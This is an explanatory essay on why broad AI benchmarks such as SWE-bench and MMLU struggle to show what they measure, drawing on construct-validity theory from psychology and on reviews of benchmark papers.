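# Why broad AI benchmarks such as SWE-bench and exam-style tests struggle to say what they measure

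## What a benchmark score is, and what makes a measurement valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems today are large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large bodies of text to answer questions, write computer code and, given the right tools, carry out longer jobs on a computer. Two kinds of benchmark are common in reports about these models. Coding benchmarks, of which SWE-bench is the best known, require models to make working changes to real software. Exam-style tests such as MMLU consist of questions with short or multiple-choice answers, which are checked against an answer key. Scores on both are usually percentages.

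In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns argues that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. They do not much care how it does on a particular set of mathematics problems. A general-purpose benchmark is one whose score people present or read as evidence of broad ability rather than of success at one defined task.

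*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes a benchmark's task, metric and phenomenon, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as an example. The task is to answer the problems, the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key, and the phenomenon they are supposed to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can download and check the task and the metric, but the claim that they measure mathematical reasoning is an interpretation that has to be argued for.

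### One coding task from start to finish

GitHub is a website where programmers store and jointly develop software, with each project's code kept in a repository. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can file a short written report called an issue. A programmer with a solution then submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied.

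Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from this history. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and discarded every case in which the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

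One of them comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task. A user had reported that the function kernS, which turns a typed formula into a symbolic expression, crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1). The code used a variable before assigning it a value.

The model under test receives the text of this issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests or the gold patch, which is the original human code change that resolved the issue. It has to find the faulty lines and write its own patch, a file listing which lines to remove and which to add. The scoring program applies that patch and runs the hidden tests. One test, which came with the original fix, checks that kernS now turns the troublesome input into the right expression. It failed on the old code and has to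 pass on the new code. Other tests, called regression tests, passed before the fix and must still pass, so a model gets no credit if it repairs kernS but breaks something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks resolved.

The kernS bug is small and sits in a large codebase. The average SWE-bench repository has about 438,000 lines of code in some 3,000 files, and the average gold patch changes 33 lines in one or two of them. The median task has 51 regression tests.

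Tests of this sort can catch subtle errors. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, in which a heading came out wrong when a certain setting was on. The model edited the correct function, but wrote the code as though the setting were always on. A hidden test that ran Sphinx with the setting off failed, so the model failed the task. No test checks whether a patch is readable or efficient, however. Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests alone could not guarantee reliable code, since model-written solutions were often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human ones.

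A benchmark score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, rose from 2.7% with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files to 28.3% with a more elaborate one called CodeR. A pass rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The official SWE-bench website offers one comparison of whole systems, however they were built, and another of models that all run in the same minimal scaffold, with a command line and little else. Even in the second comparison, results from the scaffold's first and second major versions are not necessarily comparable, according to the site.

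SWE-bench is now a family of benchmarks. OpenAI produced one of them, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 after finding that some of the original tasks had unfair tests or vague descriptions. It asked 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, dropped every task in which any reviewer found a serious fault, and kept 500. The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take a developer who could work out the solution. They estimated under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

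SWE-bench Pro is a later and larger relative of SWE-bench, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 11 are public, 12 are held out and 18 contain companies' proprietary code. These figures come from *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026), which lists nine coding benchmarks from the reports on three leading models of autumn 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). The nine include SWE-bench Pro and two other descendants of SWE-bench, but the original and SWE-bench Verified no longer appear. Of the eight benchmarks with enough documentation to analyse, seven still report a pass rate, though some now add graded judgements of code quality.

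### One exam question and its key

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students gathered from freely available practice exams and similar material. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the key has 76, because both ends of the list count. (75 is there for anyone who just subtracts.)

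To score a model, the researchers gave it the question and the options, followed by the word "Answer:", and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The model got the point if the most probable letter matched the key, regardless of how it arrived at that letter. Other set-ups have the model write its answer out. Under the *GPQA* instructions in Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, the model must reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter in a set format. The score is again accuracy.

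Multiple-choice tests have a floor that coding tasks lack, because blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, so by this formula it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing. The formula is crude, since a model that can rule out two options does better than a blind guesser, but it shows why a score of 44% reflects command of much less than 44% of the material. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a score of 34.5% on the same test for non-specialist online workers and estimated about 90% for experts.

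Two harder tests, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, have since come into use alongside MMLU. GPQA contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the field scored 65% on it and skilled outsiders with web access scored 34%. Model reports often use its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* presents it as a response to models that had passed 90% on MMLU. *SCOPE* (2025) describes its format as a mix of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, many of which include images or diagrams.

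### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists faced the problem of inferring abilities from test scores long before language models existed. They call what a test is meant to measure a construct, which is an ability or property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. The standard account of how to connect a score to a construct goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955).

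Cronbach and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together.) If the only purpose is to predict sweating, that figure and a description of the study are enough. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might just as well measure academic ambition. One could check whether people who know the students well rate the high scorers as tense, and whether the scores are nearly unrelated to the students' career aims, which would be unexpected if the test measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. A claim about what a test measures gains support when predictions from the network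 come true and loses support when they fail.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence of this kind supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the score. Cronbach and Meehl wrote: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Messick (1995) made this idea the centre of a unified theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which treats every other sort of validity evidence as evidence about what the score means. He had already insisted in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity comes in degrees. The question "Is SWE-bench valid?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies an interpretation of the score and asks how well the evidence supports it.

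A valid measurement doesn't require a perfect definition at the outset. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which began as the vague notion that some things feel hotter than others. Mercury columns agreed roughly with touch but turned out to be far more regular, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. A benchmark of general ability could in principle also start from a rough idea and become more trustworthy than the impressions it first had to match, but the thermometer earned that trust through many successful predictions about other things.

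Reliability only requires consistency. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) place reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. Running a model twice on SWE-bench Verified tests reliability. Comparing its score on Verified with its score on SWE-bench Pro is a little closer to testing validity, but it remains near the reliability end because both benchmarks use issues, patches and hidden tests. Comparing either score with the judgments of experienced programmers who have worked with the model for a month would be much closer to a test of validity.

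Several narrower terms name the kinds of evidence that a validity argument draws on:

- *Content validity* concerns whether the items are a fair sample of the whole range of things the tester is interested in. For a test of bug fixing, this means asking which bugs, in what software.
- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that work differently.
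- *Discriminant validity* is the absence of strong agreement with measures of other things.
- *Predictive validity* is the success of the score in forecasting some later outcome. An employer need not care whether anyone can arrange blocks, to take Cronbach and Meehl's example, if the score on a block test forecasts good work.

Discriminant validity is probably the least intuitive of these, and Campbell and Fiske give a good example of a test that lacked it. A test of "social intelligence" from the first half of the twentieth century had parts on remembering names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising states of mind. These parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at .31 to .48, with the part of an ordinary mental-ability test that used the same kind of exercise. There was no sign of a separate social intelligence in the data.

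The same case shows how a test's format affects its scores. Kearns is hopeful that even if individual benchmarks have problems, many of them together should give a better estimate of an ability. This reasoning holds as long as the problems differ between benchmarks. If ten multiple-choice tests all reward skill at eliminating options, their results will agree, and averaging them will not remove that skill's effect on the score.

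Messick divided the faults a test can have into two basic kinds. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a software engineering test would if it contained only bug fixes. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ because of something other than the construct, which can raise or lower them. Poor readers who know the science may score too low on a science test written in difficult prose, while pupils who happen to know the passage already may score too high on a reading test. Similarly, an AI model may lose points because it puts the right answer in the wrong format, or gain them because the questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

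What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick conceded that this can be contentious. For example, following a rigid answer format is irrelevant to knowing chemistry but matters for being a useful office assistant. If a benchmark never names its construct, it is unclear what counts as irrelevant. Berndt and colleagues checked eight coding benchmarks for an explicit statement of the construct and found it in two of them. They had to infer the construct for the other six, including SWE-bench Pro, but they note that this does not make any of the benchmarks invalid.

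### From 60 out of 100 to a programmer's job

Suppose a model, in some scaffold, passes 60 of 100 bug-fixing tasks. People might draw any of the following conclusions. Each is stronger than the one before and needs additional evidence.

1. "In this run, it passed 60 of these 100 tasks." This is a record of an event. It needs a log of the model version, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and a scoring program that worked.

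2. "It passes these tests 60% of the time." Language models often produce different output on different runs, so this needs repeated runs. A single run cannot distinguish a system that always solves the same 60 tasks from one that has a 60% chance at every task. The first would score 60 each time. The second would typically vary by about five tasks in either direction, since √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) is 4.9.

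3. "It would pass about 60% of tasks like these." Now someone has to define "like these" and show that the 100 tasks are a fair sample. If they are a random sample, the usual 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%, and it ought to be wider if many of the tasks come from the same few projects. SWE-bench is not a random sample of bugs: it has only those whose fixes came with tests, in 12 popular projects. Such caution is rare in any case. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

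4. "It can fix about 60% of such bugs." This needs evidence that passing the tests and fixing the bug are the same thing, which means having competent people read both the patches that passed and the patches that failed. It also needs some assurance that the model worked out the fixes and did not remember them, given that the original repositories are public and OpenAI considers it likely that models have trained on them.

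5. "It is good at software engineering." Berndt and colleagues point out that producing code that passes tests does not necessarily establish an ability to understand requirements, design a system, review other people's code or maintain what already exists. One would want measures of those activities, made by other methods, and a finding that models with higher pass rates also do better on them. If that finding held up, the broad reading would be reasonable even though the 100 tasks contain nothing but bugs.

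6. "It can do 60% of a programmer's job." The unit has changed here, from tasks to work. Say that the 60 solved tasks would take a person 15 minutes each and the 40 unsolved ones two hours each. The model has then done 15 hours' worth of work out of 95, or 16%. If fixing bugs fills a fifth of a programmer's week, that comes to about 3% of the job. These numbers are invented, and they could err in the other direction too, since the model may be able to do a lot of the remaining four fifths that nobody tested. To replace them with real ones would take a study of how programmers spend their time, and then a comparison of the score with what happens when the model joins in the work.

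A claim that one model is better than another can hold even when faults in the benchmark lower both scores. If faulty tests make ten of the 100 tasks impossible, both models fail the same ten and their ranking stays the same. But faults that favour one model, such as a scaffold that suits it better, can distort the comparison. Similar scores also do not imply similar abilities. In one of the original SWE-bench experiments, which gave the models the files they needed to edit, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the purpose, resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did.

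## How coding and exam scores came to stand for general ability

The first computing benchmarks were programs that buyers ran on several computers to decide which one to purchase. By 1976, the US government used libraries of such programs in its own purchasing. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) trace how AI researchers later adopted benchmarks for narrow practical tasks, then stretched them to cover abilities as broad as vision and language understanding.

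### Speech recognition and the common task

In the 1980s Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted what Jelinek called the Common Task Framework. The organisers released training data with the correct answers, such as recordings with their transcripts. Research groups each built the best system they could from this data, and a referee scored every entry.

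The framework grew out of distrust of researchers, whom an influential critic had accused of falling for glamorous theories and neglecting actual performance. According to the abstract of a talk at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, DARPA's common tasks began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" and turned out to be very good at helping researchers communicate and explore a complicated set of problems. Groups that had updated their results twice a year could now test a change every hour.

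A score on such a task needed little interpretation. If DARPA wanted transcripts and a system got one word in ten wrong, the agency knew roughly how accurate its transcripts would be, provided the test recordings resembled the speech it wanted transcribed. Scores were similarly easy to interpret in FERET, a face recognition programme that the US government funded with more than $6.5 million from 1993 to 1998. Before FERET, few developers had reported results on a shared set of photographs, so nobody could make an informed comparison of their methods.

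Elsewhere in machine learning, the link between the score and a practical need was already weaker. The UC Irvine repository, which dates from 1987, offered researchers small datasets, including one for telling species of iris apart. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, complained in 2012 that years of competing to classify irises and mushrooms had brought no visible benefit to botany or mycology. Researchers used the scores to argue that one learning algorithm was better than another, which assumes that an algorithm that does well on irises also does well on other tasks.

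### ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) introduced a collection of photographs that aimed to provide "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". The collection then held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, all within 12 branches such as mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit. The plan was to expand it to about 50 million images.

From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used about 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, described it more soberly in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They called it the standard benchmark for "large-scale object recognition" and said its goal was to estimate what photographs contain "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation", meaning finding and labelling pictures.

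On the contest's main measure, a system could offer five guesses for each photograph and made an error only if none of them matched the label. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained human made errors on about 5% of the images, so people began to describe the 2015 result as "super-human". That description was true only of this task, which included identifying many breeds of dog. Companies competed over differences as fine as that between a Blenheim Spaniel and a Welsh Springer, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A person with excellent eyesight could easily do worse than the system because they didn't know the breeds.

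By then, people were interpreting ImageNet results much more broadly. Fei-Fei Li, one of ImageNet's creators, called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision, on the way to artificial visual intelligence. Raji and colleagues report that people often cited rising ImageNet scores as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI, and give a 2018 example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. They add that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the benchmark to inflate its marketing claims.

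Later research solidly supported part of the broad reading. Models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on many other image datasets. Researchers even built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it, with noisy images from the web. When they trained the important model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A claim in 2015 that the winning design was better at classifying images than its predecessors therefore held well beyond the contest. But the accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so a score of 96% did not mean that computers could now recognise 96% of objects.

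### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets into a broad test named the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and, in several of them, whether one sentence follows from another. A public leaderboard ranks systems by their average score across the nine tasks.

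Wang and colleagues called their benchmark, GLUE, "general" because people who know a language can use it for any task, whereas most systems at the time were built for particular tasks. GLUE therefore includes some tasks with hundreds of thousands of training examples and others with only a few thousand or a few hundred. A system that can apply what it has learned elsewhere should do well on the tasks with few examples, where a system that learns every task from scratch should do badly. Even Raji and colleagues, who argue that no fixed dataset can measure general ability, grant that a test of this kind can in principle measure one specific sort of generalisation. Wang and colleagues also described GLUE more modestly, as rewarding good performance on "a circumscribed set of tasks".

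Systems overtook the human score on GLUE within about a year. Two early language models, GPT and BERT, scored 72.8 and 80.2, and by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. But GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of sentence pairs, which the researchers had written to test particular difficulties. For one pair, a system must decide whether "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" implies that the speaker has never seen a hummingbird. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformed guessing, people scored 0.80 on this set and the models 0.42. The pairs are deliberately awkward, and Wang and colleagues had warned against treating them as a measure of overall performance. Still, a system could beat people on GLUE's average score and remain far behind them at working out what a sentence implies.

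Much the same team reported these results in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder replacement for GLUE. They concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although much remained to be done towards the benchmark's goals. They offered SuperGLUE as a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding. The team kept two of its eight tasks from GLUE and chose the rest from about 30 proposals. Each task had to be within reach of most college-educated English speakers and have public training data and an automatic scoring method. These are sensible rules for a contest, but they don't amount to a theory of what understanding consists of. Every task counts equally in the overall score because the team had no fair criterion for weighting them differently.

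In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The SuperGLUE paper had described a narrower goal, language technology for English.

### MMLU in papers and in company announcements

Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that if models could match people on GLUE and SuperGLUE so quickly and still be well below human level at language as a whole, those benchmarks must be missing something important. They built MMLU, a test with more subjects and harder questions. They wrote that models would need "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability" to do well on it, and they expected it to remain a useful goal for a long time. They used multiple-choice questions largely because written answers are hard to grade.

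MMLU was also meant to measure something narrower, the knowledge that a model picks up from its training text, and its many subjects made it ideal for finding blind spots. GPT-3's average of 43.9%, for example, hid a range from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, which is about what guessing would give. The average also didn't show that the model could recite the order of operations but gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

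Companies mostly cited the average in their announcements. In December 2023 Google's chief executive said that a version of its Gemini model had "a score of 90.0%" and was "the first model to outperform human experts" on MMLU, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*. Mark Zuckerberg later said that Meta's latest Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU".

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert score rather than having experts take the test. For questions from real exams, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess. Their overall estimate was 89.8%, so Gemini led by 0.2 percentage points over a figure that was partly guesswork. Even if the expert figure were exact, that lead would be smaller than the standard error of a 90% score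 on 14,079 questions, which is about 0.25 points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,079) is roughly 0.0025. It would have been fair to describe Gemini as about level with the estimate for experts.

Google's claim was confined to the test, but listeners may interpret it more broadly. Emily Bender, a linguist and one of Raji's co-authors, told The Markup that she would not ask a language model a medical question, but might if someone presented its exam score as its credentials. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recalled that when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, many people thought AI was about to replace lawyers, even though lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's research papers and progress reports warn that academic benchmarks "are not foolproof", and that a good score on a health benchmark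 is not enough. Readers had to look in those technical documents to find the warnings.

### SWE-bench

Like Hendrycks, Jimenez and colleagues thought models had outgrown the available tests. They chose programming because the problems can be very hard while a computer can still check the answers. The subtitle of their paper is a narrow question about whether language models can resolve real GitHub issues, but in the abstract they claim more broadly that advances on SWE-bench are steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". They argued that the tasks require skills such as finding a few relevant lines in a very large codebase and coordinating changes across files. That is a reasonable argument about the test's content, but it does not establish that higher-scoring models are more useful to programmers. Their claim was also about future models, as the best model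 at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it called the benchmark a more reliable test of the ability to solve "real-world software issues". It also used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how far a model could act on its own, a category in its safety framework, but warned that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of that category. The release gives a good reason not to take the percentage at face value, since the same model, GPT-4o, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified with the best open-source scaffold. The score roughly doubled because OpenAI had removed tasks that it considered unfair and the remaining ones were somewhat easier on the whole.

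### Two reviews of benchmark papers

These famous cases might be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues looked at the field more systematically, starting with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts checked those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, an expert filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was for, how its makers chose the tasks and scoring, and what they concluded from the results.

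Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a stated and widely agreed definition. While 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, the experts were generous about what counted, accepting as evidence a suggestion by the makers that their design better captured what users want. Just under a third of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of most of the articles cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

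Only 46 articles in the review were coded by two experts, and their average agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is equivalent to giving the same answer 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question, or 68% of the time on a question with three options. The review's exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, especially the one for contested definitions, because deciding whether a definition is contested takes much more judgement than checking whether an article has error bars.

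The review's coverage is also uneven. Bean and colleagues note that they excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and that GPT-4o mini may have wrongly discarded some articles. The keyword search may matter even more, because it required the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract. The MMLU and SWE-bench papers don't use that word in either place, so a literal search would miss both. The review is good evidence about common practice among researchers who build benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the few tests that companies advertise.

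Berndt and colleagues started with the companies' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One of them read the original publications of the nine coding benchmarks cited there, with help from a language model, and inferred what a benchmark was meant to measure wherever its makers had not stated it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Construct | Stated or inferred | Cited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
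| DeepSWE | 113 original programming tasks | software engineering | stated | all three |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks by project maintainers | coding | inferred | GPT, Claude |
| FrontierSWE | 34 tasks, from scientific computing to AI research | not analysed | – | Claude, Gemini |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 tasks: code questions, test writing, restructuring code | software engineering | inferred | GPT |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 GitHub issues in nine programming languages | software engineering | stated | Claude |
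| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 JavaScript tasks with images or video | bug fixing | inferred | Claude |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 changes to existing projects | software development | inferred | Claude |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | command-line use | inferred | all three |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 web applications to build | web development | inferred | Gemini |

The label "software engineering" covers three quite different sets of tasks, so someone who reads that a model is strong at it would have to look up whether the model fixed reported bugs, answered questions about code or wrote large new features. The inferred labels are also one reader's interpretation. The label for SWE-bench Pro comes from a remark that the benchmark better captures the complexity and diversity of real software development, and another reader might have called the construct "resolving issues".

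The scoring varies less than the tasks do. Seven of the eight analysed benchmarks report a pass rate, while Vibe Code Bench reports the share of possible user actions that work in the finished application. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also grade submissions against written criteria, which for FrontierCode include the quality of the tests and respect for the project's conventions. FrontierCode's stated goal is code that a human reviewer would accept into the project, which is much more specific than "coding ability".

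Berndt and colleagues call their study preliminary, and they did not systematically check what validation the benchmark makers had done. This is another reason not to treat an unnamed construct as proof that a benchmark is invalid. But nobody can judge whether the tasks cover the construct until someone names it.

### Why the single number persists

Anyone who launches a model has to compare it with others, and a score on a familiar test is a short way to do that. Narayanan told The Markup that a widely used benchmark is hard to abandon, even if it is poor, because people want to compare new models with old ones. Tests therefore stay in use after the systems they were meant for have been replaced. HellaSwag, a 2019 benchmark about how everyday scenes are likely to continue, still appeared in press releases for chatbots years later. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, said that "we kind of just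 made these benchmarks up" and that models at the time were good for answering questions about a Wikipedia article.

Companies also want to impress people such as customers, investors and other researchers. Chief executives now quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For that purpose, "outperforms human experts" is more useful than a table of 57 subjects with a note on how Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert score. Companies can also choose which tests to mention. Only two of the nine coding benchmarks in the table appear in the reports for all three models.

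Combining many tasks into one ranking makes the comparison easier to read but less stable. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A is ahead. Then two weaker models join. They trail both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's are 2, 2 and 1, an average of about 1.7, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging the scores themselves, as GLUE does, avoids this problem, but then someone has to decide how much each task should count.

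Developers can easily optimise a score that a computer can calculate, which is a large part of why benchmarks have been so useful. ImageNet was central to the rise of deep learning, and BERT's strength first became clear on GLUE. But developers can also raise a score by preparing for the test, much as a weaker student who has crammed can beat a stronger one who hasn't. The ImageNet contest limited this by giving everyone the same training data. Language models learn from web text that differs between companies, and outsiders generally don't know what it contains. Researchers have found that ImageNet rankings hold up on other datasets. This is encouraging for MMLU and SWE-bench, but because of the difference in training data, we can't assume that their rankings hold up too.

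## The argument that a test of general ability has no defined content

It is harder to say what belongs in a test of language understanding or intelligence than in a test of speech transcription. Raji and colleagues based a much-cited case against general-purpose benchmarks on this difficulty. Their title, "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", refers to a 1974 Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

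The argument starts from the premise that every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. ImageNet had millions of photographs, but 45% of those in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. An ImageNet based on Hindi searches would have very different pictures of weddings, and even of spices. GLUE has "language" in its full name but tests only English.

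Raji and colleagues also argue that researchers assemble "general" benchmarks from whatever is at hand, and they call the resulting sets of tasks "samples of convenience". They would expect the makers of a real test of progress towards general abilities to choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, an English-language database of words that other researchers had built for another purpose. Many of the tasks in the GLUE family began as suggestions from colleagues, which the team screened for practical problems such as licensing and awkward formats. None of GLUE's tasks covers pragmatics, the way people convey more than their words literally mean.

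They conclude that no dataset can represent general ability, though they do not object to benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. They also conclude that the label "general" misleads people. The label leads researchers to focus on whatever the dataset happens to contain, and companies cite the scores in their marketing.

### Is such a test impossible, or have the existing ones not earned the name?

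The paper's stronger claim is that no benchmark can measure general ability, so improving or enlarging the existing ones will not produce one that does. Its weaker claim is that existing benchmarks have not been shown to measure general ability.

The strong claim does not follow just from the fact that a test is finite. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters estimates the opinion of a whole country to within about three percentage points, even though the sample is a tiny, specific set of people. This works because the pollster knows which population the sample comes from and how its members were chosen. The strong claim therefore holds only if general ability has no such population to sample from.

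The argument is right if "general" means covering every possible problem. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, discusses the No Free Lunch theorem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Under this theorem, all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a test of ability at all of them would give every system the same score. Suppose a system sees three binary digits and has to predict a fourth. There are 16 possible strings of four digits, and every prediction rule is right for exactly eight of them.

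But almost everyone who speaks of general ability means ability across the tasks that people care about, and Chollet argues that general intelligence only makes sense relative to a scope of that kind. Once someone has set the scope, a test can in principle sample from it, which greatly weakens the claim that a test of general ability has no defined content.

The weaker claim, which is about missing evidence, is much better supported. Raji and colleagues examined only ImageNet and the GLUE family, but the complaint about convenience also applies to MMLU, which uses freely available practice questions, and to SWE-bench, which includes only fixes that came with tests. Later evidence can still show that a convenience sample is informative. Despite ImageNet's arbitrary list of categories, model designs ranked in the same order on it as on a deliberately different dataset, which nobody could have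 known from reading the list.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite the review by Bean and colleagues and conclude from the lack of validity evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading". That doesn't follow, since an unvalidated benchmark may still measure its construct well.

### What the tasks are a sample of

"Fixed issues from 12 Python repositories" describes a population. Anyone can list its members, count them, draw some at random, and look up whether a disputed issue belongs. They can also say exactly which issues SWE-bench leaves out, such as those whose fixes have no tests.

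"Software engineering" does not describe a defined population of tasks. It is unclear whether it includes finding out what a customer wants, or whether designing a database counts as one task or forty. "Reasoning" is even less clearly defined. Raji and colleagues make a similar point about GLUE, which combines knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. The rules of a language are relatively self-contained and apply to texts on any subject, but the list of facts a reader might need has no natural end.

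A test can sample from "software engineering" only after someone lists its parts and decides how much each counts. The right list and weights depend on the test's purpose. Branford and Kraft, following a framework by Wallach and colleagues, give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with human thinking. They need different tests, though neither is wrong about what mathematical ability is.

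Benchmark makers assign weights to skills even when they have no view on how much each skill should count. Four of GLUE's nine tasks test inference, so inference makes up 44% of the average. In SuperGLUE, inference makes up two of eight tasks, or 25%, and question answering makes up half. Both averages are supposed to represent general language understanding, but inference's share fell without any discovery that it is a smaller part of that ability.

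Such choices can decide which model comes first. Take an invented benchmark with 300 bug-fixing tasks and 100 code-review tasks:

| | Bug fixing | Code review | Average of the two subtests | Average over all 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 63.75% |

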